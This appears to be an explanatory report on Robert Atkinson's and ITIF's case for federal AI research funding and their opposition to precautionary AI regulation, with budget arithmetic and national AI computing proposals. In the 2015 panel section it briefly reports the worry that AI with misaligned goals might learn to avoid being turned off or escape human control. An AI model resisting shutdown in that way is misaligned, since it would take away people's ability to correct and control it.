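# Robert D. Atkinson's case for federal funding of AI research

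## Who Robert Atkinson is and why he wants government to pay for research

Robert D. Atkinson is an American policy analyst who founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, in 2006 and led it until 2026. He argues that the US government should spend much more on research, including research on artificial intelligence (AI). He also argues against precautionary regulation of AI, meaning rules that restrict a technology until someone shows it is safe enough. He holds both positions because he thinks new technology is the main source of rising incomes and markets on their own produce too little of it.

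### Career

Atkinson earned a doctorate in city and regional planning at the University of North Carolina. As a project director at the Office of Technology Assessment, he led a study of how information technology was affecting American cities. The office advised Congress on science and technology until Newt Gingrich's Republican majority closed it in the mid-1990s. He then ran the Rhode Island Economic Policy Council, a body of state officials, business leaders and union leaders, and wrote the state's economic development strategy. His last post before ITIF was vice president of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to centrist Democrats, where he wrote about broadband, privacy, offshoring and tax breaks for research.

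According to ITIF's page about him, *Robert D. Atkinson*, he has testified before Congress more than thirty times, and every administration from Bill Clinton's to Joe Biden's gave him a seat on an advisory body. The first Trump administration appointed him to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international forum. A commentary published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013), a Washington think tank, named him among three thinkers worth attention on the government's role in the economy. The commentary, which appeared two years before AI became one of his regular subjects, described much of his work as urging federal spending on science and technology.

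Daniel Castro, who had joined ITIF in 2007, succeeded Atkinson as president on May 4, 2026 (ITIF, 2026). Atkinson stayed on as a senior fellow.

### ITIF and the companies that support it

ITIF is a nonprofit that publishes reports, briefs officials and argues for particular laws. Its published principles include the beliefs that innovation is "almost always a force for good" and that economic policy exists to raise income per head. ITIF thinks governments do this best by speeding up innovation and growth, not by redistributing income or constraining innovation. A reader who does not share those premises will find some of Atkinson's conclusions about regulation less compelling, however good the evidence for them.

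The Center for Data Innovation is a part of ITIF with staff in Washington, London and Brussels. It works on data and AI policy, according to its *About the Center*, and Castro directed it before he became president. The Center's staff wrote most of the detailed proposals for AI funding, while Atkinson supplied the general economic argument and the larger budget figures.

Most of ITIF's larger donors are companies. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists 61 donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, of which 55 are firms and trade associations, five are family or charitable foundations, and one is anonymous. The firms include Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, several other chipmakers, and large drug and telecommunications companies. One of the foundations, Smith Richardson, supported an 18-month research project on the industries ITIF thinks the United States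 must keep to compete with China. That project was the subject of ITIF's *National Economic Power Conference* (2026).

Several of these donors have a direct interest in what Atkinson recommends. Nvidia sells the chips that AI researchers use, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power, and all the AI companies hire people whom federal grants helped to train. The same companies would bear the cost of strict AI rules. ITIF says it protects its editorial independence through an internal code of ethics. It does not publish the size of each gift, so an outsider cannot work out how much of its budget comes from companies that build or sell AI.

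### Basic research, applied research and spillovers

Basic research is done to gain general knowledge, without a particular product in mind, as when a mathematician studies why large neural networks learn as well as they do. Applied research has a practical aim, such as training a network to find tumours in scans. Official statistics include a third category, experimental development, in which a firm uses existing knowledge to make a new or better product. Together, the three make up research and development (R&D).

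Development is by far the largest category of R&D. Of the $937 billion spent on R&D in the United States in 2023, $625 billion went to development, $174 billion to applied research and $138 billion to basic research. These figures come from *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026), by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the statistical office of the National Science Foundation.

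Companies already have good reason to invent things they can sell, but Atkinson argues that taxpayers should fund research too because of spillovers, the benefits of research that go to people who did not pay for it. This is an old argument in economics. Suppose a firm could spend $10 million to find a cheaper way to train AI models, and expected to earn $8 million from the method. Other firms would pick up the idea from publications and from employees who change jobs, and they and their customers would gain another $7 million. The total benefit would be $15 million, so the project would leave the country $5 million better off. But the firm would lose $2 million, so neither it nor any other firm facing the same figures would start the project.

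A government can close the gap by paying for the research itself, for instance through a university grant, or by giving the firm a subsidy or tax credit of a little more than $2 million. Atkinson has proposed both. But if the firm expected to earn $12 million, it would go ahead without help, and a public grant would only replace money it was ready to spend, which economists call crowding out. Large spillovers therefore justify a subsidy only when the private return falls short of the cost, which officials who award grants can rarely observe directly. The problem is smaller for basic research, since a general result is hard to sell and few firms would pay for it anyway. Some of the $7 million may also go to foreigners, which Atkinson later used to argue for shifting money toward applied research.

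Atkinson collected estimates of the size of spillovers in ITIF's *Why Federal R&D Policy Needs to Prioritize Productivity to Drive Growth*, the 2019 report in which he asked for an extra $40 billion a year of federal R&D. In the studies he reviewed, a firm that raises its R&D by 1 percent raises its own productivity by 0.05 to 0.25 percent. For whole economies, a 1 percent rise in the accumulated stock of R&D goes with a 0.06 to 0.61 percent rise in productivity. David Coe and Elhanan Helpman estimated 0.23 percent for the G7 countries. Atkinson gave the example of the chipmaker Intel, which spent $12.7 billion on R&D in 2016. He argued that most of the effect of that spending went to the organisations around the world that used its faster chips.

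The figures are higher for economies than for firms, as one would expect if spillovers are large. But the two ranges overlap heavily and measure slightly different things, since one concerns a firm's investment and the other a country's accumulated stock. Atkinson also acknowledged that the studies do not separate basic research from applied research or development. Most R&D is development that businesses pay for, so these estimates are weak evidence of what one more federal dollar would achieve in AI or in other fields.

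### Innovation economics

Atkinson calls his school of thought "innovation economics". ITIF's *Economic Doctrines and Policy Differences* (2008) contrasts it with three established doctrines (conservative and liberal versions of mainstream economics, and a modern form of Keynesianism) and criticizes all three for ignoring technology. Atkinson (2009) gave the fullest short account of innovation economics in *Making Washington Focus*. He argued that innovation drives growth, and that economists should give priority to studying growth over recessions or the efficient use of existing resources. He also argued that markets, though important, need strong public policies to produce as much innovation as they could.

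He has other reasons for the last claim besides spillovers. Some research is so uncertain that private investors stay away even when the likely payoff is good. Firms also fail to coordinate. For example, a hospital may put off buying electronic records until other hospitals and software makers settle on a format, while those groups wait for hospitals to buy.

This puts him at odds with those who would leave technology to markets. To represent that side, Atkinson quoted the economist Greg Mankiw, who had advised George W. Bush. Mankiw argued that officials lack the foresight to choose which industries should grow, and that the Soviet Union would have succeeded if officials had such foresight. On this view, a government helps innovation most by keeping taxes simple and rules few. Atkinson replied that such a policy leaves a country with less growth than it could have. ITIF's *Economic Profile*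 (2015) states more bluntly that promoting innovation and productivity is the government's most important economic task, even when its policies "distort" the market.

He disagrees as firmly with people who think government's main job is to restrain companies. In 2009 he complained that many Democrats left innovation to business, saw their own job as helping "the little guy", and too often tried to protect Americans from innovation with regulatory and trade barriers. ITIF now calls the more hard-line version of this view "anti-corporate populism". Atkinson co-wrote a book defending large firms, *Big Is Beautiful* (2018), and ITIF wants regulators to treat companies alike whatever their size. Neither he nor ITIF opposes all regulation. ITIF accepts rules that serve a reasonable public purpose with as little harm to innovation as possible, and says governments should help workers and regions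 that new technology displaces. But both consider policing companies less important than paying for research and working with them.

In support of his doctrine, Atkinson cited studies in which innovation accounts for as much as 90 percent of growth in income per head. Such estimates generally use a method associated with the economist Robert Solow, which calculates how much growth comes from additional capital and education and attributes the remainder to technology. The remainder includes whatever the economist failed to measure, so the figure is less certain than it looks. Atkinson knew this, and quoted Moses Abramovitz's remark that the remainder was "a measure of our ignorance". Few economists doubt that technology matters enormously for long-run growth, but a large unexplained remainder does not show what government can do to increase growth.

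Atkinson conceded in the 2009 essay that conventional economists already accept public funding of science because markets undersupply it. This spillover argument is enough to support grants for basic AI research, so one can agree with him about those and reject the rest of innovation economics. He needs the rest to justify his more contested proposals, in which government also pays for technology, shares costs with groups of companies and favours some industries over others. Mankiw's objection about foresight is strong against these proposals. In 2009 Atkinson answered it by calling for policy experiments, which is reasonable but gives Congress little help in deciding how much to spend.

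### The fall in federal R&D

Atkinson has long complained that Congress treats research as one more expense. In the 2009 essay he proposed a national investment budget, which would separate spending that increases future growth and tax revenue from items such as farm subsidies. He also recalled that Congress authorised more money for science in the America COMPETES Act of 2007 but then mostly did not provide it.

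He most often shows the neglect with federal R&D as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). In *Measuring What Matters*, his July testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Atkinson (2026) put it at 1.86 percent at the height of the Cold War and around 0.62 percent now. Both figures are right. The official annual series in NCSES's *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025) peaks at 1.86 percent in 1964 and gives an estimate of 0.62 percent for 2023. NCSES has since estimated 0.63 percent for 2024. The table gives selected years from the series.

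| Year | Federal government (% of GDP) | Business (% of GDP) | All R&D (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 1.86 | 0.86 | 2.79 |
| 1978 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 2.07 |
| 1985 | 1.21 | 1.34 | 2.64 |
| 2000 | 0.66 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| 2009 | 0.87 | 1.70 | 2.78 |
| 2023 | 0.62 | 2.56 | 3.39 |

Nearly all of the fall since 1964 happened before 2001. The share dropped steeply from the mid-1960s to the late 1970s, recovered somewhat under Ronald Reagan, and dropped again in the 1990s. Since 2000 it has fluctuated without going far below its level that year. The comparison also starts from the highest year on record, in the middle of the Moon programme and the arms race. A falling share doesn't necessarily mean less money. After inflation, federal funding rose from $142 billion in 2023 to an estimated $148 billion in 2024.

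Business has more than made up for the decline in federal R&D spending as a share of GDP. The federal government paid for 67 percent of American R&D in 1964 and 18 percent in 2022, yet the country now spends a larger share of its income on R&D than it did at the Cold War peak. Atkinson's defenders can fairly answer that companies mostly pay for development, which is a poor substitute for the research that spillovers discourage them from funding. But the 1.86 percent figure also covered R&D of every kind, including weapons development, so it does not show how much research the government used to fund. (Elsewhere in the same testimony Atkinson wrote, even more loosely, that federal support for "research" had reached 2 percent of GDP.) Basic research from all funding sources grew from 9 percent of American R&D in 1953 to 15 percent in 2023, or from roughly 0.1 percent of GDP to 0.5 percent.

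ITIF has not always used the same measure. In an April blog post, ITIF (2026) reported that the federal government's R&D had fallen from 0.62 percent of GDP in 1964 to 0.28 percent in 2024. Those figures differ from Atkinson's almost certainly because they count only the R&D that the government carries out in its own laboratories and research centres, and leave out what it pays universities and companies to do. An NCSES table gives both measures for 2022, with 0.28 percent for R&D the government carried out and 0.63 percent for R&D it funded. Atkinson's measure is the right one for an argument about who should pay for research, and it shows the larger fall, of about two thirds compared with a little over half.

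Neither measure is specific to AI. Federal R&D includes work on crops, cancer and fighter aircraft, so federal AI research could grow quickly even if total federal R&D stayed flat as a share of GDP.

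## 2015 to 2020: more money for AI research, and no precautionary regulation

AI became one of Atkinson's regular subjects in 2015, when several prominent scientists and businesspeople were warning that very capable machines might one day escape human control. Atkinson thought these warnings could make politicians less willing to fund AI research. Over the next five years he argued for more research money and against slowing the technology down, and in 2019 he proposed a specific, large research budget.

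### The 2015 panel

On June 30, 2015, ITIF held a panel discussion in Washington on whether superintelligent computers would threaten humanity. "We should be doubling AI research. We should be tripling AI research," Atkinson said, according to the news site InsideSources. He expected AI to cure diseases and reduce poverty. He also supported money for safety work, and according to ITIF's summary of the event, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, he agreed that researchers should already be working on safety precautions. But he warned that "doomsday scenarios" could dry up research funds or cause a backlash that stopped progress.

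Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied that AI would threaten humanity only if people made it a threat, and that far too little work was going into preventing this. He worried about machines whose goals differ from ours, especially if they learned to avoid being turned off. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI safe, said that even a 5 percent chance of human extinction would be a huge problem. FedScoop's account of the same panel, *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, also reports his objection that researchers spent billions of dollars a year on making machines more capable and very little time on making them conform to human goals. He said he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI.

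Nobody on the panel opposed AI research, and Atkinson, Russell and Soares all wanted safety research. They disagreed about whether talking publicly about catastrophe did more harm than good. The answer depends partly on how soon dangerous systems might arrive, and the panelists' estimates of the time until superhuman AI ranged from 5 to 150 years.

### The Luddite Award

In December 2015, ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse for its annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed mechanical looms in the early nineteenth century. The nine other nominees included campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons and states that restricted automatic licence plate readers. In his report on the nominees, which Gizmodo quoted, Atkinson wrote that fully autonomous AI was "more like a century than a decade" away. He thought the campaign against AI could end funding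 for all AI research except work on how to control it.

AI alarmists won ITIF's Luddite Award in January 2016 with 27 percent of a public vote. Announcing the result, Atkinson said that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were not Luddites, but that their warnings frightened policymakers and were likely to erode support for research. He acknowledged that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk did.

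By then, Russell and Tegmark (2015) had already replied to Atkinson in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised open letters on AI risk. They pointed out that AI had attracted more investment than ever during the two years in which the debate about its risks intensified. The new money included a billion-dollar commitment to OpenAI, much of it from Musk. They also argued that neglecting safety was the greater threat to funding, since an accident could destroy public confidence in AI. The hardest safety questions might take decades to solve, they added, so researchers should start early even if the danger was distant and Atkinson was right that they had a century.

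On the available evidence, Russell and Tegmark were right about funding, since there has been little sign since then that fear of AI led to cuts. In 2020 the White House proposed to double federal AI research outside defence. University researchers faced a loss of federal money in 2025, but Fortune (2025) attributed the threat to general cuts at the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation (NSF), under a president who had ordered officials to strengthen American dominance in AI. In 2026 Scientific American reported that the White House was promoting AI in government science while lawmakers asked about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants. Atkinson could still argue that funding would have grown faster without the warnings, but nobody can check that.

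### The innovation principle

Atkinson's fullest early account of how governments should treat AI was *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future* (2016). He rejected fears that AI would destroy most jobs, make people stupid, end privacy, entrench bias or exterminate humanity. He wrote that AI systems are tools like shovels and tractors, and argued that developing them more slowly would slow income growth and progress in health care.

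He therefore argued that governments should follow what he called the innovation principle. They should assume that AI will be fundamentally good and address its risks "if and when they arise, rather than slowing the technology". He contrasted this with the precautionary principle. In ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Castro and a colleague later summarised the precautionary principle as "better to be safe than sorry" and said they preferred targeted solutions to specific problems if they occurred.

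Suppose a hospital wants to use software that looks for tumours in scans. Under a strict precautionary rule, regulators would bar the software until trials showed it was safe. Under Atkinson's rule, the hospital could start using it, and regulators would step in if it missed too many tumours. Atkinson thought AI's errors should be compared with those people make, and he expected AI to make fewer.

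In the same report, Atkinson asked policymakers to significantly increase support for AI research, including research to make AI safer, more secure and more transparent. He thought safety needed work that government should fund, but he opposed slowing the technology to make it safer.

A government can fund AI research and regulate AI at the same time. In *Why the United States Needs a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), written for the Center for Data Innovation, Joshua New asked for research money and proposed that regulators hold companies accountable for serious harm from their algorithms. He opposed blanket transparency rules and any new regulator devoted to algorithms. He compared his proposal with vehicle safety standards, which do not require cars to be perfectly safe. But carmakers have to meet those standards before they sell a car, so the comparison supports some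 rules made in advance.

In a *Wall Street Journal* article of November 2020, which the American Security Council Foundation reposted, Atkinson also predicted that Joe Biden would spend more on AI research than Donald Trump had. He thought Biden might require companies to use algorithms they could explain, which he called "somewhat problematic" for the industry. Yet the research on transparency that he had requested in 2016 would make such a rule cheaper for companies to follow. His case for funding rests on the spillovers of research, so one can accept it without accepting his case against regulation.

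Dealing with risks as they arise also depends on being able to repair the damage afterwards. This is often possible, as when a bank finds that its software has turned down good borrowers, changes the software and compensates them. But at the 2015 panel Russell compared AI with climate change and nuclear weapons, and warned of a tipping point after which the harm could not be reversed. If he was right, a government that waited for the harm would act too late.

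Atkinson answered in 2016 that human-level machines were unlikely, and that people would never build them unless they were largely safe. The second claim assumes that developers can tell in advance whether such a machine is safe, but Russell and Soares thought nobody had worked out how to do that. Atkinson's argument about the harm from delay is better, because some of that harm is irreversible too. For example, a patient could die while regulators are still studying a diagnostic tool that would have helped. Governments therefore have to compare the likely losses from delay with the likely losses from an accident, and the result will vary by system. The innovation principle is a sensible starting point for scheduling software but a poor one for a system whose failure could kill many people.

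AI has progressed faster than Atkinson's report forecast. He wrote that we would be lucky if machines became smart enough to make us a sandwich, and he argued that computer chips were improving more slowly and that progress outside deep learning (the training of large neural networks) was modest. On November 20, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could succeed about half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. This removes much of Atkinson's reason for thinking there was plenty of time to deal with the possibility that AI will escape human control, though it does not prove that AI will do so.

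### Putting a figure on it

New's request in the Center's 2018 strategy was more specific about how much Congress should spend, and on what, than calls to double AI research or increase it significantly. He asked for at least $200 million a year more for AI research at NSF. In 2017 the agency had funded $122 million of core AI research but left unfunded another $174 million of proposals that it judged competitive or highly competitive. The increase would have been slightly more than enough to fund them all. This is a good way to set a budget, because it starts from research that scientists were ready to do and that NSF had judged worth funding.

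New also worried that companies were hiring away the people who train new researchers. In 2015, Uber hired 40 researchers and scientists from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The share of new computer science PhDs taking private-sector jobs rose from 38 percent in 2005 to 58 percent in 2015. New therefore proposed five-year awards for up to 1,000 academic AI researchers, on condition that they stayed in academia, and fellowships for at least 1,000 doctoral students.

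Atkinson made his own proposal in September 2019, in the ITIF report on R&D and productivity. He wanted Congress to add $4 billion to the annual federal R&D budget each year for ten years, until it was $40 billion above its expected level. He chose a gradual increase so that the supply of scientists and engineers could catch up. The full increase would have equaled 28 percent of federal R&D spending in 2017.

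Atkinson wanted all the new money to go to research that raises productivity, the amount an economy produces for each hour of work. The fields he had in mind included AI, self-driving vehicles, 3D printing, new materials, faster computers, the life sciences and robotics, which he thought was perhaps the most important. He did not say how much of the $40 billion should go to AI.

He wanted at least $4 billion a year for research institutes funded jointly by government and industry, compared with about $330 million for the existing network of manufacturing institutes in 2016. Companies would choose the research and pay at least half the cost. He also wanted NSF to give about 200 leading academics, in fields such as AI and robotics, $1 million a year each for five years, at a cost of $200 million a year, or half a percent of the full increase. Like New, he hoped to keep good researchers in universities,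 where they spent much of their time applying for grants and often earned less than they could in industry.

Atkinson devoted only a short passage of the report to AI. He expected it to raise productivity mainly in office work, such as scheduling meetings and assessing insurance applications, and to help robots with jobs such as picking crops. He accepted that Google, Facebook and Microsoft were already paying for AI research, but thought government should fund longer-term and riskier work. He cited a 2016 White House report that warned industry was unlikely to invest enough in some important areas of AI. He added that AI funding from NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had fallen between 2007 and 2017. His case would have been stronger if he had identified particular AI problems that companies were neglecting.

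### Picking winners

Atkinson expected free-market economists to object that the government would be "picking winners", or choosing investments that markets could choose better. He replied that a tax credit for research lets firms decide what to study, and that much of the direct spending would go to early research that companies rarely do alone. He added that the joint institutes would get public money only where companies had put in their own.

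The first reply works for the tax credit, but less well for the $40 billion. Atkinson wanted the White House to draw up a national plan for productivity research, and budget officials to rate most federal research as high, medium or low for its expected effect on growth. That would mean choosing fields, even if not individual companies. He argued that private firms make such judgements every day. They do, but they lose their own money when they are wrong. He also admitted that there were "few if any studies" of which fields would do most for productivity.

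Requiring companies to share the cost gives officials some evidence that the research is useful. It also makes crowding out more likely, because a company willing to pay half might have been willing to pay for everything. Atkinson cited several studies that found public funding increases companies' own research spending. An OECD study found that each government dollar given to a firm led to $1.70 of research on average, including 70 cents of the firm's own money. Other studies found that a dollar spent in universities or government laboratories led companies to add 10 to 30 cents. These are averages across many programmes, but they are a reasonable answer to the claim that public money merely replaces private money.

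Another objection was that governments cannot change an economy's long-run growth rate. Atkinson answered in 2019 that if government-funded research led to artificial general intelligence, growth would clearly be much higher. He offered this as a thought experiment, not a prediction. In 2016 he had called human-level machines unlikely and compared AI to a shovel, but a technology that could transform a whole economy's growth rate is harder to regulate like an ordinary tool.

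### The arithmetic of the 2019 plan

The largest benefits in the report depend on an assumption about growth. The Congressional Budget Office expected productivity to grow by 1.4 percent a year. Atkinson calculated what would happen if it grew by 3.4 percent, roughly the rate of the 1960s, after five years for the research to take effect. In 2039 the government would have an extra $1.2 trillion, after allowing for higher spending on items such as pensions and interest, and federal debt would be 92 percent of GDP instead of 176 percent. Atkinson assumed for this calculation that the policy would produce 3.4 percent growth, and did not derive that figure from the $40 billion.

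Atkinson's figures allow a rough check, though the calculation is this report's, not his. The federal government spent $143 billion on R&D in 2017, and businesses paid for about two thirds of all American R&D, so the national total was at least about $430 billion. An extra $40 billion a year would have raised it by at most 9.3 percent. If the higher spending lasted long enough, the accumulated stock of research would grow by about the same percentage. In the middle estimate that Atkinson used, a 1 percent larger stock raises output by 0.23 percent, so output would end up about 2.1 percent higher (9.3 × 0.23).

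Two extra percentage points of annual growth for 15 years would have a far larger effect, making output about a third higher ((1.034 ÷ 1.014)¹⁵ ≈ 1.34). The table compares this with the result for each estimate in Atkinson's report.

| Assumption | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| $40 billion a year, low estimate (0.06) | 0.6% |
| $40 billion a year, middle estimate (0.23) | 2.1% |
| $40 billion a year, high estimate (0.61) | 5.7% |
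| Growth of 3.4% instead of 1.4% for 15 years | 34% |

The calculation favors Atkinson's case in some ways, because the stock of research would take decades to adjust fully and the plan would not reach $40 billion a year until its tenth year. Research aimed at productivity might raise output more than average R&D does, but it would have to be about 16 times as effective to produce the growth he described. Extra private research would not make up the difference either. If every federal dollar produced $1.70 of research, as in the OECD study, the middle estimate would still be an increase of only 3.6 percent.

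The plan would also have raised the tax credit rate for business research from 14 percent to at least 25 percent. Atkinson cited estimates that each dollar of credit leads to between $1.30 and $2.00 of additional research, so this would have raised output further. But at the middle estimate, the country's stock of research would have to grow to well over double its size to raise output by a third. A bigger credit and $40 billion a year would be very unlikely to achieve that.

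Atkinson also made a more modest and more plausible claim. He wrote that the $40 billion would more than pay for itself even if annual growth rose only from 1.4 to 1.5 percent. After 15 years, output would be about 1.5 percent higher, or some $400 billion in an economy of roughly $27 trillion, the size his figures imply for 2039 without faster growth. Under his assumptions about taxes and related costs, the government would collect about $50 billion more a year. The middle estimate gives a slightly larger long-run gain than this, though the low estimate gives a much smaller one. The research could therefore plausibly cover its yearly cost eventually.

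### The 2020 budget

In February 2020 the Trump administration proposed a large increase in AI research funding while cutting the overall science budget. The White House put federal spending on AI research outside defence at about $1 billion in fiscal year 2020. It wanted to raise this to at least $2 billion by 2022 and to spend more on quantum computing, according to Axios' *Trump wants to double quantum, AI R&D budgets* (2020). ITIF (2020) applauded the proposal the next day, and Stephen Ezell, one of its vice presidents, said the increases were urgently needed because countries in Europe and Asia were investing heavily. His statement did not mention the cuts in the same budget.

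The Computing Research Association, which represents computer scientists, listed those proposed cuts in *President's Budget Proposes Big Cuts to R&D, but Big Boost to AI/Quantum* (2020). The budget would cut research funding at NSF by 6 percent, the Energy Department's Office of Science by 17 percent, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology by 19 percent. NSF's spending on AI would rise from $487 million in 2019 to $830 million in 2021. The association welcomed the AI money but opposed the budget as a whole, partly because progress in AI depends on other fields. It cited social scientists who help develop ethical guidance for AI and economists who study its effects on workers. It also noted that Congress had essentially ignored the president's proposed research cuts for the previous three years.

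Atkinson had opposed such cuts before. In March 2019 he criticised the administration's previous budget in a statement for ITIF (2019), singling out a proposed 9 percent reduction at NSF. In October 2020 ITIF (2020) posted an excerpt from a *WIRED* article in which he called for the government to reverse the slump in research support. Alongside Atkinson's views, the reporter wrote that the increases for AI and quantum technology had come at the expense of other areas, which fits what Atkinson had said about earlier cuts.

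It also fits his 2019 plan, in which he promised that existing curiosity-driven research would keep its funding. But in the same plan he asked Congress to favour research that raises productivity, and cited the study of black holes as research that does little for it. The two positions were compatible as long as the money for AI was new. When total funding was shrinking, as in the 2020 proposal, his ranking of fields gave officials a reason to take money from the other sciences.

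## 2020 to 2026: shared computing for AI researchers

The grants Atkinson proposed in 2019 would have paid mostly for people and projects. AI researchers also need powerful computers, and few universities can afford enough. From 2020, his colleagues at the Center for Data Innovation argued that the federal government should buy much more computing power and share it among researchers. The government created such a programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), but with far less money than its planners wanted.

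### Why universities lack computing power

Training a neural network takes a vast number of simple calculations, many of which a computer can do at the same time. Researchers therefore use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many small processors that work side by side. The Center's policy analyst Hodan Omaar (2020), in *How the United States Can Increase Access to Supercomputing*, compared an ordinary processor to a sports car and a GPU to a lorry, which makes each trip more slowly but empties a house sooner. In high-performance computing, a fast network joins many processors so they can work on one large problem.

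These systems are expensive and fall behind newer ones within three to five years, so a university has to keep finding money for replacements. It also needs specialists to run them, and those specialists can earn far more in private companies. An academic who publishes a result for anyone to use cannot recover these costs from customers, as a technology company can. The case for public computing therefore rests on the same spillover argument as the case for research grants.

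Federal money had also moved away from the typical academic user. Between 2010 and 2019, the Energy Department's annual spending on high-performance computing rose from $277 million to $538 million in constant dollars, while NSF's fell from $325 million to $167 million. The Energy Department mostly buys the largest machines, which serve relatively few projects, while NSF pays for smaller ones that suit the many researchers with modest needs. Omaar thought these researchers were most of the people working on AI.

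ITIF had called for more federal support in *The Vital Importance of High-Performance Computing to U.S. Competitiveness* (2016), which Atkinson wrote with Stephen Ezell. Omaar drew on that report for the point that hardware was improving more slowly, so programmers had to find more of the speed gains.

### Omaar's $10 billion proposal

Omaar asked Congress to spend $10 billion on high-performance computing over five years, with at least $500 million a year going through NSF and $1.5 billion a year through the Energy Department. She based these sums on researchers' requests for computer time, which were more than three times what NSF's machines could provide and three times what the Energy Department's could. Three times NSF's 2019 spending on high-performance computing is $501 million, almost exactly the annual minimum she requested for NSF.

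Requests for free computer time are a weak guide to how much a government should buy. Researchers may request more than they would buy with grant money, and they may inflate their requests if they expect to receive only part of what they ask for. Computing also tends to get cheaper, so tripling the supply should not require three times the money. But the requests leave out researchers who never applied because they thought they had no chance. New's 2018 count of competitive but unfunded proposals was a better guide.

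Omaar suggested ways to limit waste. She wanted universities that received money to install software that measures how efficiently people use a machine, and NSF to ask researchers every year what they needed. She also suggested renting some computing capacity from cloud companies. Renting works well when demand comes in bursts or a job divides into independent pieces. It works less well for jobs like weather forecasting, where each part of the calculation depends on the others and the processors must constantly exchange results.

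### Innovation and competitiveness

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NSF and the White House science office to appoint a task force to plan a shared National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). When the task force asked for public comments, Omaar and Castro sent it a full design, the Center for Data Innovation's *RFI Response National AI Research Resource* (2021).

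The detailed case for NAIRR came from Atkinson's colleagues, and ITIF's *Comments to OSTP and NSF on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)* (2021) presented it as the Center's work. But Omaar and Castro took a central definition from a 2017 paper by Atkinson, which defined competitiveness as an economy's ability to compete in world markets without subsidies or protection. Innovation means developing a better product, process or way of organising work, whether or not anyone sells the result abroad.

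The task force wanted NAIRR to promote both innovation and U.S. competitiveness, and Omaar and Castro warned that the two aims could lead to different decisions. They imagined two researchers, one developing AI for construction and the other for manufacturing. Both would deserve equal consideration if NAIRR's purpose were innovation, but the manufacturing researcher should come first if its purpose were competitiveness, because factories sell their goods abroad and builders mostly work at home.

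The distinction matters most when the project that does less for competitiveness is the more valuable one. Suppose NAIRR has time for only one of the two projects, and the construction project would save Americans $50 million while the manufacturing one would save them $30 million. An official who cared about innovation would choose construction, but one who cared about competitiveness might choose manufacturing and give up $20 million in savings. The spillover argument doesn't support choosing manufacturing, because cheaper housing is as much a gain as cheaper exports. An official who prefers manufacturing needs another reason, such as national security or rivalry with China.

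Omaar and Castro proposed separating the aims. Academic and government researchers in any field would compete for computer time on the merits of their proposals. Companies would receive vouchers to buy time and advice at supercomputing centres, with larger vouchers for projects that better fitted a national competitiveness strategy. A third channel would support minority-serving institutions, such as historically Black colleges and tribal colleges.

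The academic channel has the strongest justification, since Omaar and Castro expected it to produce general knowledge that everyone could use. They acknowledged that companies already had reasons to invest in computing, so the vouchers would probably crowd out some private spending. But they also thought NAIRR would have to support applied research to make the country more competitive. Atkinson took this preference for applied research much further in 2026.

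Even within one channel, officials would have to decide what fairness meant. Omaar and Castro pointed out that an instruction to help as many researchers as possible could lead to at least two rules. Suppose useful work takes ten hours of computing a week, one researcher has none, two others have eight hours each, and NAIRR has four hours to give. To leave as few researchers as possible below ten hours, officials should give two hours to each researcher who has eight. To help the worst-off first, they should give all four to the researcher with none, leaving all three below ten hours.

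### A corporation, local machines and auctions

Omaar and Castro modelled the organisation on the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a private non-profit that Congress created in 1967 to distribute federal money to local radio and television stations. The broadcasting corporation owned no stations and made no programmes. Congress would likewise fund a new computing corporation that owned no computers. The president would appoint its board, subject to Senate confirmation.

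The corporation would fund machines at universities and research institutes, much as local stations received grants. It would also fund shared services such as a national research cloud, which would be a separate non-profit comparable to National Public Radio. The cloud's members would offer computing time to researchers across the country and get access to government data in return. A university that needed its own machine for teaching or for sensitive data could stay out of the cloud.

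To decide where new machines should go, Omaar and Castro looked for places that did a lot of research with little computing. They used requests made between 2017 and 2019 to XSEDE, an NSF system for sharing supercomputers. Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Illinois already had plenty of capacity. Utah and South Dakota both had little, but they would favour Utah because it had a well-known institute for scientific computing and imaging, while they could identify no facility in South Dakota that did high-level research. An institution in a state like South Dakota might first have to raise its research funding, seek partners in industry, or show that a machine would help to train underrepresented groups.

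This rule would avoid leaving expensive computers idle, but it favours places that have already succeeded. A university without a good machine will struggle to recruit the researchers whose demand would justify one. Omaar and Castro admitted that their data covered only some academic users. They also noted that researchers at minority-serving institutions often did not know what computing was available, so counting requests would undercount their needs. They proposed better publicity and staff to help new users, which would make later figures more reliable.

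Once officials had chosen the sites, they would hold a reverse auction, in which bidders compete to accept the smallest payment. If three groups offered to build and maintain the same machine for $20 million, $17 million and $14 million, the third would win. Bidders could be companies, or partnerships of universities, firms and local governments. Omaar and Castro cited a European programme that planned to spend €8 billion on supercomputers between 2021 and 2027, including €1 billion from industry. They cautioned that the auction rules would need care, because a low bidder might skimp on upkeep or a chipmaker might accept a loss to attract future customers.

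### The objection from AI Now and Data & Society

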